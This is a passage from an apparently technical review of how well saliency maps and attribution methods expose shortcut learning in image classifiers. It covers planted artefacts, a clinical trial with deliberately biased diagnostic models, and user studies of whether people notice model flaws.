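Here $e$ is the difference between a region's actual rank and the rank the regression predicts. The correlation is high if the audited model and the sex model differ from the reference model in the same regions. A second map shows how much each region contributes to the correlation.

Achara and colleagues tested OSCAR on celebrity portraits (is the hair blond?), chest X-rays (is there fluid around the lungs?) and brain scans (does the patient have Alzheimer's disease?). In each case they selected training images so that the answer was strongly linked to sex. Of the 10,000 training portraits, 4,975 showed blond women, 4,975 showed men who were not blond, and only 50 broke the pattern. The correlations ranged from 0.76 to 0.97. As they added more images that broke the pattern, the correlation fell towards zero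 for the X-rays and turned negative for the portraits. The test images stayed the same, so conspicuous image features alone can't easily explain this change either.

In the portraits, the regions that contributed most were in the lower part of the face. In the X-rays, they were spread widely. This fits the authors' suggestion that breast tissue casts a shadow over much of the image, though they warn that this human explanation may not match how the model works.

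To check that the regions mattered, they weakened the network's internal signals there and strengthened those in regions linked to the task. For one network trained on the portraits, accuracy on the worst-performing combination of sex and hair colour rose from 21% to 75%. When they made the same adjustments elsewhere in the image, accuracy on that group stayed at 21% on average. The benefit was much smaller for the X-rays, where accuracy on the worst-performing group rose from 26% to 30% for one network and fell slightly for another. OSCAR also assumes that the images are aligned, so that a given region shows roughly the same part of the face or body in each one.

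### Shortcut groups

A single ranking for the whole dataset can hide a shortcut that affects only some images, just as averaging over all the horses would have weakened the evidence of the tag. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) extends OSCAR by computing the comparison separately for each image. Each image gets two maps, one showing the regions that support the link to the attribute model and the other showing those that support the link to the reference model. The method then sorts these pairs of maps into recurring patterns, usually eight. It mostly uses non-negative matrix factorisation, which can assign an image to several patterns.

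They tried it on five datasets, again after linking the answer to another attribute in the training data. The datasets contained portraits, chest X-rays, birds on land or water backgrounds, tissue samples from different medical centres, and skin lesions from different image collections. Error rates differed a good deal between the groups. In one portrait group, the audited model had misclassified nine of the ten most typical images, which mostly showed men and mostly showed blond people.

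This suggests that an auditor could use the groups to decide which images to look at first. Achara and colleagues estimated each group's error rate on half of the test images and used it to rank the other half by risk. The riskiest 20% of images contained between 31.5% and 73.8% of all the errors, depending on the dataset and network, compared with about 20% for a random fifth. A simpler score that ignores the groups did better in nine of the ten cases. It ranks an image as risky if the audited model's map has little in common with the reference model's. The groups are therefore more useful for seeing what kinds of failure exist than for finding the images where the model fails.

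Tests that covered part of the image gave mixed support. For one of the bird classifiers, covering the eighth of the image most closely tied to the task cut accuracy by 26.5 points, while covering a random eighth cut it by 8.7. Covering the supposed shortcut regions raised accuracy by 1.3 points, so the network evidently did not need them to recognise birds. If these regions drove the shortcut, covering them should also have made accuracy more even between birds on usual and unusual backgrounds, but the gap between the best and worst combinations of bird and background grew slightly. A background fills most of the picture, so an eighth may have been too little to cover.

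The extension keeps OSCAR's most demanding requirement, that someone must first name a suspect attribute and have labels for it. An auditor who had never thought of source tags could not have used it on the horse classifier. With SpRAy, the auditor doesn't have to guess the attribute in advance, but must work out what each group of maps has in common.

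## Artefacts planted in radiographs and dog photographs

OSCAR requires users to name a suspect attribute in advance, which people who receive a finished model often cannot do. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations help in that situation by planting artefacts in X-rays and dog photographs and training networks to rely on them. The saliency maps highlighted a hospital tag if the image contained one, but they also tended to highlight it for networks that did not rely on it. The maps were much worse at picking out a blurred background. In a study with 200 people, participants who saw the maps did not clearly reject a faulty network, even when they knew that artefacts were possible.

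### Three artefacts and the spurious score

The networks sorted hand X-rays into five age groups, graded arthritis in knee X-rays, and recognised ten dog breeds. For each task, the researchers added an artefact to the training images of one class. They pasted a tag reading "MGH" onto the hand X-rays of children before puberty. The other artefacts were a pattern of vertical stripes and a blurred background.

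A network can train on such images and still ignore the artefact, so the researchers measured each network's reliance on it. They took images that had no artefact and that the network did not assign to the artefact's class $j$. They then added the artefact and counted how often the answer changed to $j$. With $\hat{y}(x)$ for the network's answer on image $x$, and $x^+$ for the same image with the artefact, the spurious score is

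$$\mathrm{SC}_j = P\big[\hat{y}(x^+) = j \;\big|\; \hat{y}(x) \neq j\big]$$

If pasting the tag onto 100 such X-rays changes the answer to "pre-puberty" for 90 of them, the score is 0.90. Adebayo and colleagues called a network "spurious" if it scored above 0.85 for one of the artefacts, and "normal" if it scored below 0.1 for all three artefacts and every class. The spurious networks therefore had very strong shortcuts, which ought to be easier to find than weak ones.

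### Four comparisons between maps

The researchers tested four attribution methods: plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation. Guided Backpropagation computes a gradient map but discards negative values at every ReLU on the way back through the network.

To compare maps, they used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which goes over two pictures window by window. In its usual form, the score for windows $a$ and $b$ is

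$$\mathrm{SSIM}(a,b) = \frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b + C_1)(2\sigma_{ab} + C_2)}{(\mu_a^2 + \mu_b^2 + C_1)(\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + C_2)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average brightness of a window, $\sigma^2$ its variance and $\sigma_{ab}$ the covariance of the two windows. The small constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ prevent division by zero. The score, averaged over all windows, is 1 for identical pictures. As a rule of thumb, Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.2–0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5–0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. Two pictures of random noise scored less than 0.001 in their tests.

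Write $E_s$ and $E_n$ for the maps of a spurious and a normal network, and $G$ for an ideal map that is bright on the artefact and dark everywhere else. The paper defines four measures:

| Measure | Formula | Maps it compares |
|---|---|---|
| K-SSD (known spurious signal detection) | $\mathrm{SSIM}(E_s(x^+), G)$ | Spurious network with the artefact present; ideal map |
| CCM (cause for concern) | $\mathrm{SSIM}(E_s(x), E_n(x))$ | Both networks, no artefact present |
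| FAM (false alarm) | $\mathrm{SSIM}(E_n(x^+), E_s(x^+))$ | Both networks, artefact present |
| FAM-GT (false alarm against ground truth) | $\mathrm{SSIM}(E_n(x^+), G)$ | Normal network with the artefact present; ideal map |

A good method should have a high K-SSD and low values for the other measures. If CCM is high, someone who looks only at clean images sees no sign of a problem. If FAM or FAM-GT is high, the artefact tends to look important even for a network that doesn't use it.

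### The hospital tag and false alarms

These are the average scores for the tag in hand X-rays:

| Method | K-SSD | CCM | FAM | FAM-GT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

Guided Backpropagation has the best score in the first column, a K-SSD of 0.81, which means that the spurious network's map was very similar to a picture of the tag alone. However, its CCM of 0.75 means that the spurious and normal networks had almost the same map on X-rays without a tag. On X-rays with a tag, the two networks' maps were still moderately similar (0.68), and the normal network's map also resembled a picture of the tag (0.61). It would therefore be hard to tell from a bright tag which kind of network had produced the map. Adebayo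 and colleagues cite earlier findings that methods of this type produce nearly the same map even after changes to a network's upper layers, which may explain the result.

The other methods also produced false alarms, and FAM-GT was above 0.4 for every method and task. In the knee X-rays, SmoothGrad had a K-SSD of 0.49 and a FAM-GT of 0.48, so its maps highlighted the tag about equally whether or not the network used it. For plain gradients on the dog photographs, the normal networks' maps were slightly closer to the ideal tag map (0.76) than the spurious networks' maps were (0.71).

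In 2026, Clark and colleagues found the same problem in their watermark experiment, and they attribute it to how conspicuous the artefact is. Their checks included moving the watermark around between images, which gave equivalent results. They also used singular value decomposition to extract the main pattern of variation from all the maps of watermarked images, and the watermark was clearly recognisable in that pattern for every method and every kind of training.

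They also considered a more innocent explanation. If a watermark covers part of a cat, a good network may have to take the watermark into account to discount it. A saliency map that highlights the watermark would then be accurate, even though the watermark is unrelated to the class. If so, the watermark should be brighter in maps from networks trained with watermarks on half the images in each class than in maps from networks trained without any, but there was little difference.

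### Known and unknown artefacts

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that maps can confirm a visible artefact someone already suspects, but cannot reliably reveal an unknown one. To confirm a suspicion, a person needs an image that contains the artefact and a map for the class associated with the artefact. If the network associates a tag with "pre-puberty", for example, a map for "post-puberty" would not properly test for that association.

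The paper's evidence on unknown artefacts comes mainly from CCM, which is harder to interpret than the other measures. For the hand X-rays, three of the four methods had a CCM below 0.4, so by the paper's rule of thumb the spurious and normal networks' maps were only weakly similar. A person with a single network could not use this difference as a warning, because they have no normal network to compare it with, and a map of an untagged hand cannot highlight a tag. The paper's tables also don't compare two normal networks, whose maps may differ a good deal just because the networks started from different random weights.

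CCM also assumes that the artefact is missing from the images a person inspects. The source tag on the horse photographs was just as unexpected, but it could appear in the maps because some of the photographs contained it. CCM therefore provides little information about unsuspected artefacts that are visible in the inspected images. The study with people is more relevant to that case.

### Blur, bright lines and the shape of an artefact

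The maps did much worse with the blurred background, which Adebayo and colleagues class as a non-visible artefact. K-SSD was between 0.13 and 0.35 across all methods and tasks. Even someone who suspected that the model relied on the blur would have had trouble confirming it from these maps.

Part of this failure may come from the test. The ideal map highlights the whole blurred area, but a network might need only a small part of it to detect the blur, so an accurate map could get a low score. The size of the failure is also uncertain, because another table in the paper's appendix, apparently for the same comparison on hand X-rays, has values from 0.49 to 0.92.

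An artefact can be easy to see and still be hard for a method to highlight. Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, trained networks to recognise an enlarged heart in chest X-rays. They added an artefact to between 0% and 100% of the X-rays that showed the condition. The artefact was a hospital tag, a set of bright vertical lines, or a slanted obstruction across the lower part of the image. They used two measures. One compares whole maps of the same image with and without the artefact, which should differ if the network relies on it. The other, confounder sensitivity (CS), is the share of the artefact that lies among the brightest tenth of the map's pixels:

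$$\mathrm{CS} = \frac{|\text{artefact pixels} \cap \text{brightest 10\% of pixels}|}{|\text{artefact pixels}|}$$

They computed both measures only for images whose label changed when they added or removed the artefact, so the network was known to depend on the artefact in those images.

SHAP did extremely well with the tag but poorly with the bright lines. SHAP approximates Shapley values, which credit each feature with what it adds to the output, averaged over the orders in which features could be added. The version in this study works on image patches, and Sun and colleagues suggest that a small tag is more likely than a long line to fit inside a patch. Guided Backpropagation had about the same CS whether or not the network had been trained with the artefact, much as it did with the hand X-rays.

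Sun and colleagues are more optimistic than Adebayo and colleagues. They recommend SHAP for checking an ordinary network, and found the best overall balance with Attri-Net, a classifier that bases its decisions on its own maps. But they scored the maps using the known location of the artefact, and left testing whether people would notice it for future work.

### Forcing a network to use the artefact

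Even with a planted artefact, it can be unclear what a correct map should look like. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, re-examined an earlier test with dogs and birds whose backgrounds always matched their class. They found that a network could classify the images well using either the animal alone or the background alone, so a map that highlighted the animal was not necessarily wrong. The spurious score partly avoids this problem because it shows that adding the tag changes the network's answer. But the network may still use the rest of the hand, so an ideal map that highlights only the tag may be too strict.

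Zhou and colleagues solved this by changing the labels. They took photographs of two bird species, kept each label with probability $r$ and swapped it otherwise. A network that uses only the birds then has an expected accuracy of at most $\max(r, 1-r)$. At $r = 0.5$, the birds give no information about the label. The researchers then added an artefact to every image that now had one particular label. A network that gets more than 95% of the test images right must be using the artefact.

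The artefacts were a blurred border, a dimmed centre, a stripe of shifted colour, a stripe of noisy pixels, and a watermark. The researchers measured the share of a map's total importance that fell inside the region $F$ where the artefact could appear, with $s_i$ for the importance of pixel $i$:

$$\mathrm{Attr\%}(F) = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} |s_i|}{\sum_{i} |s_i|}$$

They trained 100 networks on random labels, and 70% of these were more than 95% accurate. For those networks the share should be close to 100%, because nothing outside the region could have helped. None of the five methods achieved this consistently. SHAP was the best, with an average of 69% for a region that covered 40% of the image. A map of random noise would put about 40% there. (This was a gradient-based version of SHAP, not the one that worked on patches of chest X-rays.)

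The methods also tended to detect the presence of a watermark better than its absence. A network can recognise one class by the watermark and the other by the lack of one, but LIME has the same difficulty with a missing watermark as it had with missing snow in the rebuilt husky classifier.

Making an artefact more visible, for example by increasing the watermark's font size from 7 to 15 pixels, did not reliably help either. Only SHAP with the watermark improved consistently. Even this pattern is disappointing, because people need the most help with artefacts they can hardly see.

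In another test, the birds remained partly informative. Suppose $r = 0.7$ and the network is always right. Adding the artefact raises accuracy from 50% to 100% if the network has no other information, and from at most 70% to 100% if it already has the rest of the image. The average gain is at least 40 percentage points out of 50, so by the Shapley definition the artefact should get at least 80% of the credit. In general, its share should be at least $1.5 - r$. Many of the maps fell outside this range, including SHAP's for artefacts other than the watermark, even though SHAP is supposed to approximate Shapley values.

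Zhou and colleagues advise developers to do a "dry run" before examining a real model, by training a network that has to use a known artefact and checking that their chosen method highlights it. Given the false alarms, it would also make sense to check that the method doesn't highlight the artefact when a network ignores it.

### Explainer Divergence Scores

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) argue that the maps may contain more information about unknown artefacts than SSIM can detect. They built artificial maps for networks that classified simple shapes, with a stripe as the artefact. The "ideal" maps highlighted exactly what each network used, and the "random" maps were pure noise. The scores for the two kinds of map barely differed. K-SSD was 1.000 for the ideal maps and 0.965 for the random ones, and CCM and FAM were around 0.99 for both.

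These numbers are hard to reconcile with the near-zero similarity that Adebayo and colleagues found between random images. The scale of the maps may explain the discrepancy. If their values are tiny compared with the constants in the SSIM formula, the constants dominate and any two maps score close to 1. In any case, an SSIM score means little without a baseline from the same software and the same kind of map.

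Cardozo and colleagues trained a second classifier to predict whether an explanation came from a spurious or a normal network, instead of measuring similarity. For each artefact, they trained 100 networks of each kind. They trained the second classifier on explanations from 70 of each kind and tested it on explanations from the remaining 30. The Explainer Divergence Score (EDS) is the second classifier's accuracy on the test, so guessing would give 0.5.

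The idea comes from information theory, where the Jensen–Shannon divergence $D$ measures how different two distributions are. Here the distributions are the explanations from spurious networks and those from normal networks. $D$ is 0 bits if they are identical and 1 bit if they do not overlap. With equal numbers of each kind of explanation, the best possible second classifier would have an average loss of $1 - D$ bits. Real classifiers seldom get close enough to this limit for their loss to give a good estimate of $D$, so the researchers report accuracy instead.

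They tested Integrated Gradients on two sets of computer-generated images. In the table, "Clean image, other class" means an image without the artefact, from a class unrelated to the artefact.

| Artefact | dSprites, all images | dSprites, clean image, other class | 3dshapes, all images | 3dshapes, clean image, other class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small square | 0.80 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stripe | 0.83 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
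| Noise over the whole image | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

On 3dshapes, the second classifier could almost always recognise a spurious network from a map of an image with nothing suspicious in it. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing obvious in these maps that a person could have used to do the same, though they did not test this on people.

This only partly answers the earlier study. The second classifier had learned from 140 networks with known labels, and the spurious ones all relied on the same artefact as the spurious networks in the test. Someone who doesn't suspect a spurious correlation would have no such collection. The test also doesn't show whether the method would work for an artefact missing from its training, and simple generated shapes are very different from X-rays. Still, the results suggest that the maps change when a network learns a shortcut, even where the artefact is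 absent.

### The study with 200 people

Adebayo and colleagues tested what people could do with explanations of the dog-breed networks. About half of the 200 participants had trained a machine-learning model, while 52 had no familiarity with the field. The researchers randomly chose which participants to tell that the network might rely on artefacts.

Each participant saw one type of explanation: SmoothGrad maps, scores from TCAV (a method that measures how sensitive a class is to a concept the user supplies), or the training images that had most influenced the prediction. A control group saw only the network's predictions. Participants then rated how likely they were to recommend the network for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason. The table shows the median ratings.

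| Explanation | Not told: normal | Not told: spurious | Told: normal | Told: spurious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only participants who knew about possible artefacts and had TCAV scores rejected the spurious network, with a median of 2. With SmoothGrad maps, the median for the spurious network was 3 in both groups, so neither conclusively rejected it.

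The maps may still have helped a little. With SmoothGrad, the spurious network's median was one point below the normal network's in both groups. With predictions alone, it was the same in one group and one point higher in the other. The paper marks the SmoothGrad result for the spurious network as statistically significant among participants who had not been warned, but not among those who had, although the medians are the same. This is surprising, because a warning should have made the maps more useful, and the medians are too coarse to explain it.

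A deployment rating is also an indirect measure of whether someone noticed an artefact. One participant might spot the tag and still give a 3 because little depends on a dog-breed classifier. Another might give a 3 because the maps were confusing. The husky study tested this more directly by counting the students who mentioned snow. Participants in the dog study wrote down their reasons, so counting those who named the artefact would separate the people who missed it from those who saw it and didn't mind.

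## Clinicians shown heatmaps from a biased diagnostic model

Participants in the studies described so far had to judge a model, for example by saying how it worked or whether they would deploy it, whereas doctors use a diagnostic model to help work out what is wrong with a patient. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023), a randomised trial published in *JAMA*, tested whether saliency maps protect clinicians from a biased model. The biased model made their diagnoses clearly worse, and the maps did not significantly reduce the harm.

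A map can only correct a decision if three steps succeed. The map must mark the artefact, the person must notice that the marked area is irrelevant, and the person must then change the decision:

$$P(\text{corrected}) = P(\text{marked}) \times P(\text{noticed} \mid \text{marked}) \times P(\text{changed} \mid \text{noticed})$$

If each step worked 80% of the time, the map would lead clinicians to correct only about half their decisions. The watermark experiments by Clark and colleagues tested marking, and the husky study mainly tested noticing. The trial measured whether clinicians' final decisions improved.

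### Nine patients and three planted biases

The 457 participants were physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treated hospital patients in 13 US states. In an online survey, they read nine vignettes about patients with acute respiratory failure, each with the patient's symptoms, examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was a cause, and more than one could be.

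The clinicians diagnosed the first two vignettes without a model, to measure how well they did alone. In the next six, a model scored each diagnosis from 0 to 100. Its predictions were standard in three of these and biased in the other three, and the clinicians did not know which were which. In the last vignette, they saw advice from a hypothetical colleague instead of the model's predictions. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see explanations with the model's scores and 231 to see the scores alone.

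trials.co's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, a copy of the trial's registration, describes three biases, of which each clinician met one. One biased model always gave a high score for pneumonia if the patient was 80 or older. Another did so for heart failure if the patient's body mass index was 30 or more, and the third for COPD if the X-ray had gone through a particular image filter. Each biased model made standard predictions for the other two diagnoses.

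If a score was above 50, clinicians in the explanation group also saw a Grad-CAM map laid over the X-ray. The researchers made sure that the highlighting worked, and for the biased predictions the maps highlighted only areas unrelated to the disease. A University of Michigan press release about the trial, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, gives the example of low bone density in patients over 80. In an interview with The Hospitalist, Jabbour said the team considered these maps obvious and expected clinicians to stop relying on the model.

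Pneumonia is a disease of the lungs, so a heatmap that highlighted bone should have made clinicians suspicious, even if they did not work out that bone density stood for age. A heatmap that highlights the snow behind a wolf is suspicious for the same reason.

### Diagnostic accuracy

Accuracy here is the share of all assessments, three per patient, that matched the reference diagnosis. Without a model, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0% (95% confidence interval 68.3% to 77.8%).

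| Condition | Accuracy | Change from no model, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 73.0% | – |
| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 (+0.5 to +5.2) |
| Standard model with maps | 77.4% | +4.4 (+2.0 to +6.9) |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model with maps | 63.9% | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased model, accuracy was 2.3 points higher when clinicians saw the maps, but the difference was not significant (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The maps may have done slight harm, or they may have recovered more than half of the accuracy lost to the biased model. Clinicians who saw them still did significantly worse than clinicians without any model, so the maps did not make the biased model safe.

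The averages probably understate how much accuracy fell on the diagnosis that the bias targeted. If the whole loss came from that one diagnosis out of three, accuracy on it fell by about 34 points. According to The Hospitalist, most of the loss was in specificity, the share of patients without a disease whom clinicians correctly judge not to have it. This fits the design, since each bias raised a score and so encouraged clinicians to diagnose diseases that patients did not have.

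With the standard model, accuracy was 1.5 points higher with maps than without. The intervals in the table compare each condition with no model, and the intervals for these two conditions overlap heavily, so the gap is weak evidence that the maps helped. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a systematic review, describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons with a similar gap. The neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans alone, then with a model's prediction, then with a SmoothGrad map as well. The prediction raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, and the map raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain.

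### Did the clinicians notice?

Miliard, in *JAMA research*, quotes the researchers' conclusion that explanations "did not help clinicians recognize systematically biased AI models". But the trial's main outcome was diagnostic accuracy, not recognition of bias, and clinicians could have made the same wrong diagnosis for different reasons. Some may never have looked closely at the map. Others may have seen that it highlighted the wrong place but followed the score anyway, perhaps because it fitted the symptoms or because they assumed the model had detected something they could not see.

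Many may not have noticed. *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, an AuntMinnie news report on the trial, says that 66.7% of the clinicians did not know that AI could be systematically biased by patient demographics, so most had little reason to check the maps for signs of it. This lack of awareness may not fully explain the result, though, because participants in the dog-breed study did not clearly reject the faulty network after seeing SmoothGrad maps, even when they had been warned about artefacts.

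The survey differed from hospital work, where the results could be better or worse. The participants were fairly young, with a median age of 34, and were clinicians who decide on treatment. Specialists who read X-rays all day might have got more from the maps. But the time pressure of clinical work would probably make overreliance on a model worse, according to an editorial published with the trial.

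The researchers predicted in their registration that the maps would partly restore accuracy. The registration first appeared in October 2023, about nine months after data collection ended, so it does not prove that they made this prediction in advance. The delay matters less than usual because the result went against the prediction.

### Noticing features without predicting much better

Two other studies measured what people noticed separately from whether they could use it. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether a network would detect a cat or a horse in 14 photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007, the benchmark with the tagged horses. To help with each prediction, participants saw 12 similar images and the network's answers to them. Half of the participants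 also saw LRP maps of these 12 images, but not of the photograph itself, so they had to apply what they had learned from the maps to a new image.

The maps had a large effect on what people noticed. Participants listed the features they thought the network was sensitive to. With maps, 83.9% of the listed features were things a map can highlight, such as ears, legs or the animal's outline, compared with 54.6% without maps.

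Predictions improved much less, from 55.1% correct to 60.7% (p = 0.045). Guessing would give 50%. Alqaraawi and colleagues suggest that people find it hard to judge how much a feature will matter in a new photograph, where its size, angle or surrounding features may differ.

For horses, participants with maps also mentioned the background and colour less often than those without. If the network relied on the animal, the maps directed attention to the right place. But a map cannot highlight properties of the whole picture, such as contrast or lighting, and Alqaraawi and colleagues worry that maps could lead people to overlook them. The researchers had not planted an artefact, so the study cannot show whether participants overlooked a shortcut.

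Participants also overestimated the network, expecting it to be right 67.3% of the time when it was right on only 6 of the 14 photographs. Across all groups, they predicted its output correctly 79.4% of the time when it detected an animal that was there, but did worse than guessing when it reported one that was absent (46.9%) or missed one that was present (36.7%). Alqaraawi and colleagues caution that they did not design the study to compare these outcomes. Still, a tendency to assume the model is right would also help explain why clinicians followed biased scores.

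### An idealised map

The maps in these studies may not have been good enough. Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) examined this possibility in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, using an artificial "oracle" map. They drew it by simple rules so that most images with the same correct answer to the participants' task had the same pattern of highlighting. Real attribution methods presumably reveal less about the answer, so the oracle should help about as much as any saliency map could.

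The participants had experience with machine learning. In one task, they compared two networks meant to detect trains and buses. One had learned from correctly labelled photographs. For the other, the researchers had labelled photographs of cars, vans and trucks as trains or buses. After seeing 32 examples, participants decided which network was more likely to be right on each of 12 new photographs, and answered three questions about which one to deploy. In the other task, they predicted whether blurring part of a photograph would change a network's answer.

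Some participants saw maps only with the examples, and others saw them with the test questions too. The table shows the average accuracy.

| Maps | Choosing a network | Predicting the effect of blur |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 56.9% |
| SmoothGrad, examples only | 80.0% | 65.3% |
| SmoothGrad, examples and questions | 48.9% | 63.3% |
| Grad-CAM, examples only | 68.6% | 63.1% |
| Grad-CAM, examples and questions | 66.7% | 58.3% |
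| Oracle, examples only | 72.2% | 54.2% |
| Oracle, examples and questions | 75.6% | 68.1% |

No kind of map significantly improved performance over no map in either task. Im and colleagues made six comparisons per task, so they required a p-value below 0.0083. The result closest to this threshold was that people who saw SmoothGrad maps throughout while choosing between networks did worse than those who saw no map (p = 0.010).

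This result is weak evidence that good maps are useless. The margins of error were about ±9 to 12 points, and the published percentages suggest only about six people per condition. With the oracle map available throughout, accuracy was 8 points higher in one task and 11 in the other. Gains of that size would be worth having, but a study this small could easily fail to confirm them.

In their written answers, 41.7% of people with the oracle map mentioned that one network confused other vehicles with trains and buses, compared with 16.7% of those without maps. But the people with the map did not make significantly better choices, so there was again a gap between noticing a problem and acting on it. Im and colleagues suggest that some people who didn't mention the confusion also knew about it but did not consider it important enough to include.

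In the blur task, maps seem to have distracted people from a simple pattern. If the network had found no train or bus in the original photograph, blurring did not change its answer. Of the people without maps, 83.3% described this pattern, compared with 33.3% of those with the oracle and 12.5% of those with real maps. The pattern was visible in the network's answers alone, and people interpreting highlighted areas may have paid less attention to those answers. Im and colleagues did not test spurious correlations, which they leave for later work.

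### Müller's review of 68 studies

Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps, 47 of which compared maps with no explanation. Of these, 70.2% reported at least one null effect, 55.3% a benefit and 29.8% a cost. The figures add up to more than 100% because a study could find, for example, a benefit in one condition and none in another. They do not reflect how large or reliable the effects were. Müller did not exclude studies for poor methods, and only 52.9% of the 68 studies reported a statistical analysis of people's performance.

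The results depended heavily on the task. Müller found no convincing evidence that maps helped people classify images themselves, whether the images were easy or hard. Maps helped more often when the task was about the model, and the evidence was most consistent for detecting biases and bugs. Müller counts both the husky study and the dog-breed study as part of this evidence. The clinicians had to classify images and other patient data, so their result fits the pattern for classification tasks.

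Maps can also make people too willing to agree with a model. People tend to infer that an answer is right when the highlighted area looks informative, and in several studies this made them accept more wrong predictions. Müller cites work by Sayres and colleagues in which maps led medical experts to diagnose disease in normal images. The clinicians in the trial made the same kind of error, but the biased scores caused it, and adding maps made little difference.

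Even people looking for unintended features did not always recognise them. In a 2018 experiment by Kim and colleagues, some participants could not tell from the maps whether a network had relied on the object in a picture or on a caption printed over it. Professional developers told Balayn and colleagues that maps helped them form and test ideas about what a model was using. But some stopped searching after seeing an apparent problem in a few examples, so they could miss other problems.

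## One experiment on huskies, leaves and foxes

Most of the studies described so far concern shortcuts. Comparing shortcuts with class confusion requires testing people on both under the same conditions and scoring their answers in the same way. Colin and colleagues did this in an experiment with 1,150 recruits, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2022. The better maps helped people learn to predict the answers of a classifier that relied on snow. Maps also helped them predict the answers of a classifier of leaves. None of the six attribution methods helped them predict when a classifier would mistake one species of fox for another.

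### Learning to predict a classifier

Colin and colleagues chose each task to represent a different use of explanations. The first was detecting a bias, for which they repeated the test with wolves and huskies, using a classifier that relied on the background. The second was discovering an unfamiliar strategy. The classifier sorted leaves that an untrained person cannot tell apart, so participants had to learn from it what to look for. The third was understanding failures, for which they used a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, to tell kit foxes from red foxes.

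Participants tried to predict each classifier's answers. In each of three sessions, they studied five training images with the classifier's answers and, in most groups, a map for each image. They then predicted the answers for seven test images without maps. They could look back at earlier training images throughout.

The test had to leave out the maps because someone who saw a map highlighting snow in a new photograph might be able to read the classifier's answer from it without having learned anything about the classifier. Without the map, people must learn a rule from the training images and apply it to new ones.

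Half of the classifier's answers for the huskies and the foxes were wrong. A participant who recognised every animal and assumed that the classifier did too would therefore score 50%, the same as chance. Someone who had discovered the rule about snow could score nearly 100%. This test is stricter than the 2016 husky study, in which a student only had to mention snow or the background.

Each person worked on one task under one condition, so what they learned in one condition could not affect their results in another. One group per task saw no explanations, and six groups saw maps from different attribution methods: plain gradients, Gradient × Input (which multiplies each derivative by the value of its pixel), Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, occlusion and Grad-CAM. A control group saw maps of whatever stands out visually in the photograph. These maps don't depend on the classifier, so they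 contain no information about how it works.

That makes 24 groups, each with about 30 people after screening. Participants had to pass a practice round and a short quiz on the instructions. Each test ended with an image they had already studied, to catch anyone not paying attention.

### The Utility score

The Utility score combines all three sessions. If $a_s$ is the average accuracy in session $s$ of a group that saw maps, and $b_s$ that of the group that did not, then

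$$\text{Utility} = \frac{a_1 + a_2 + a_3}{b_1 + b_2 + b_3}$$

For Grad-CAM on the huskies, this gives

$$\frac{77.6 + 85.7 + 84.1}{55.7 + 66.2 + 62.9} = \frac{247.4}{184.8} = 1.34$$

People who had trained with Grad-CAM maps were therefore 34% more accurate than people who had seen only the classifier's answers. A score of 1 means the maps made no difference, and a lower score means people did worse with them.

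The maps also helped quickly. After five training images, the Grad-CAM group was right 77.6% of the time. The group without maps never got above 66.2%, even with 15 images to consult.

Because Utility is a ratio, its highest possible value depends on how well people do without maps. On the huskies, the group without maps averaged 61.6%, so a group that scored 100% with maps would have had a Utility of 1.62. On the leaves, the average without maps was about 75%, which limits Utility to about 1.33. A Utility of 1.13 is therefore closer to the maximum on the leaves than on the huskies.

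Another way to compare the tasks is by the share of errors that the maps removed. Grad-CAM cut wrong predictions on the huskies from 38% to 18%, a reduction of more than half. The best methods on the leaves cut them from about 25% to 15%, a reduction of two fifths. The two results are closer by this measure than by the figures of 1.34 and 1.13.

### Results on the three tasks

The table gives the Utility scores.

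| Explanation | Huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Control map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Plain gradients | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × Input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

Colin and colleagues used an analysis of variance, which tests whether groups differ more than they would by chance. The type of explanation had a significant effect for the huskies and the leaves, but not for the foxes.

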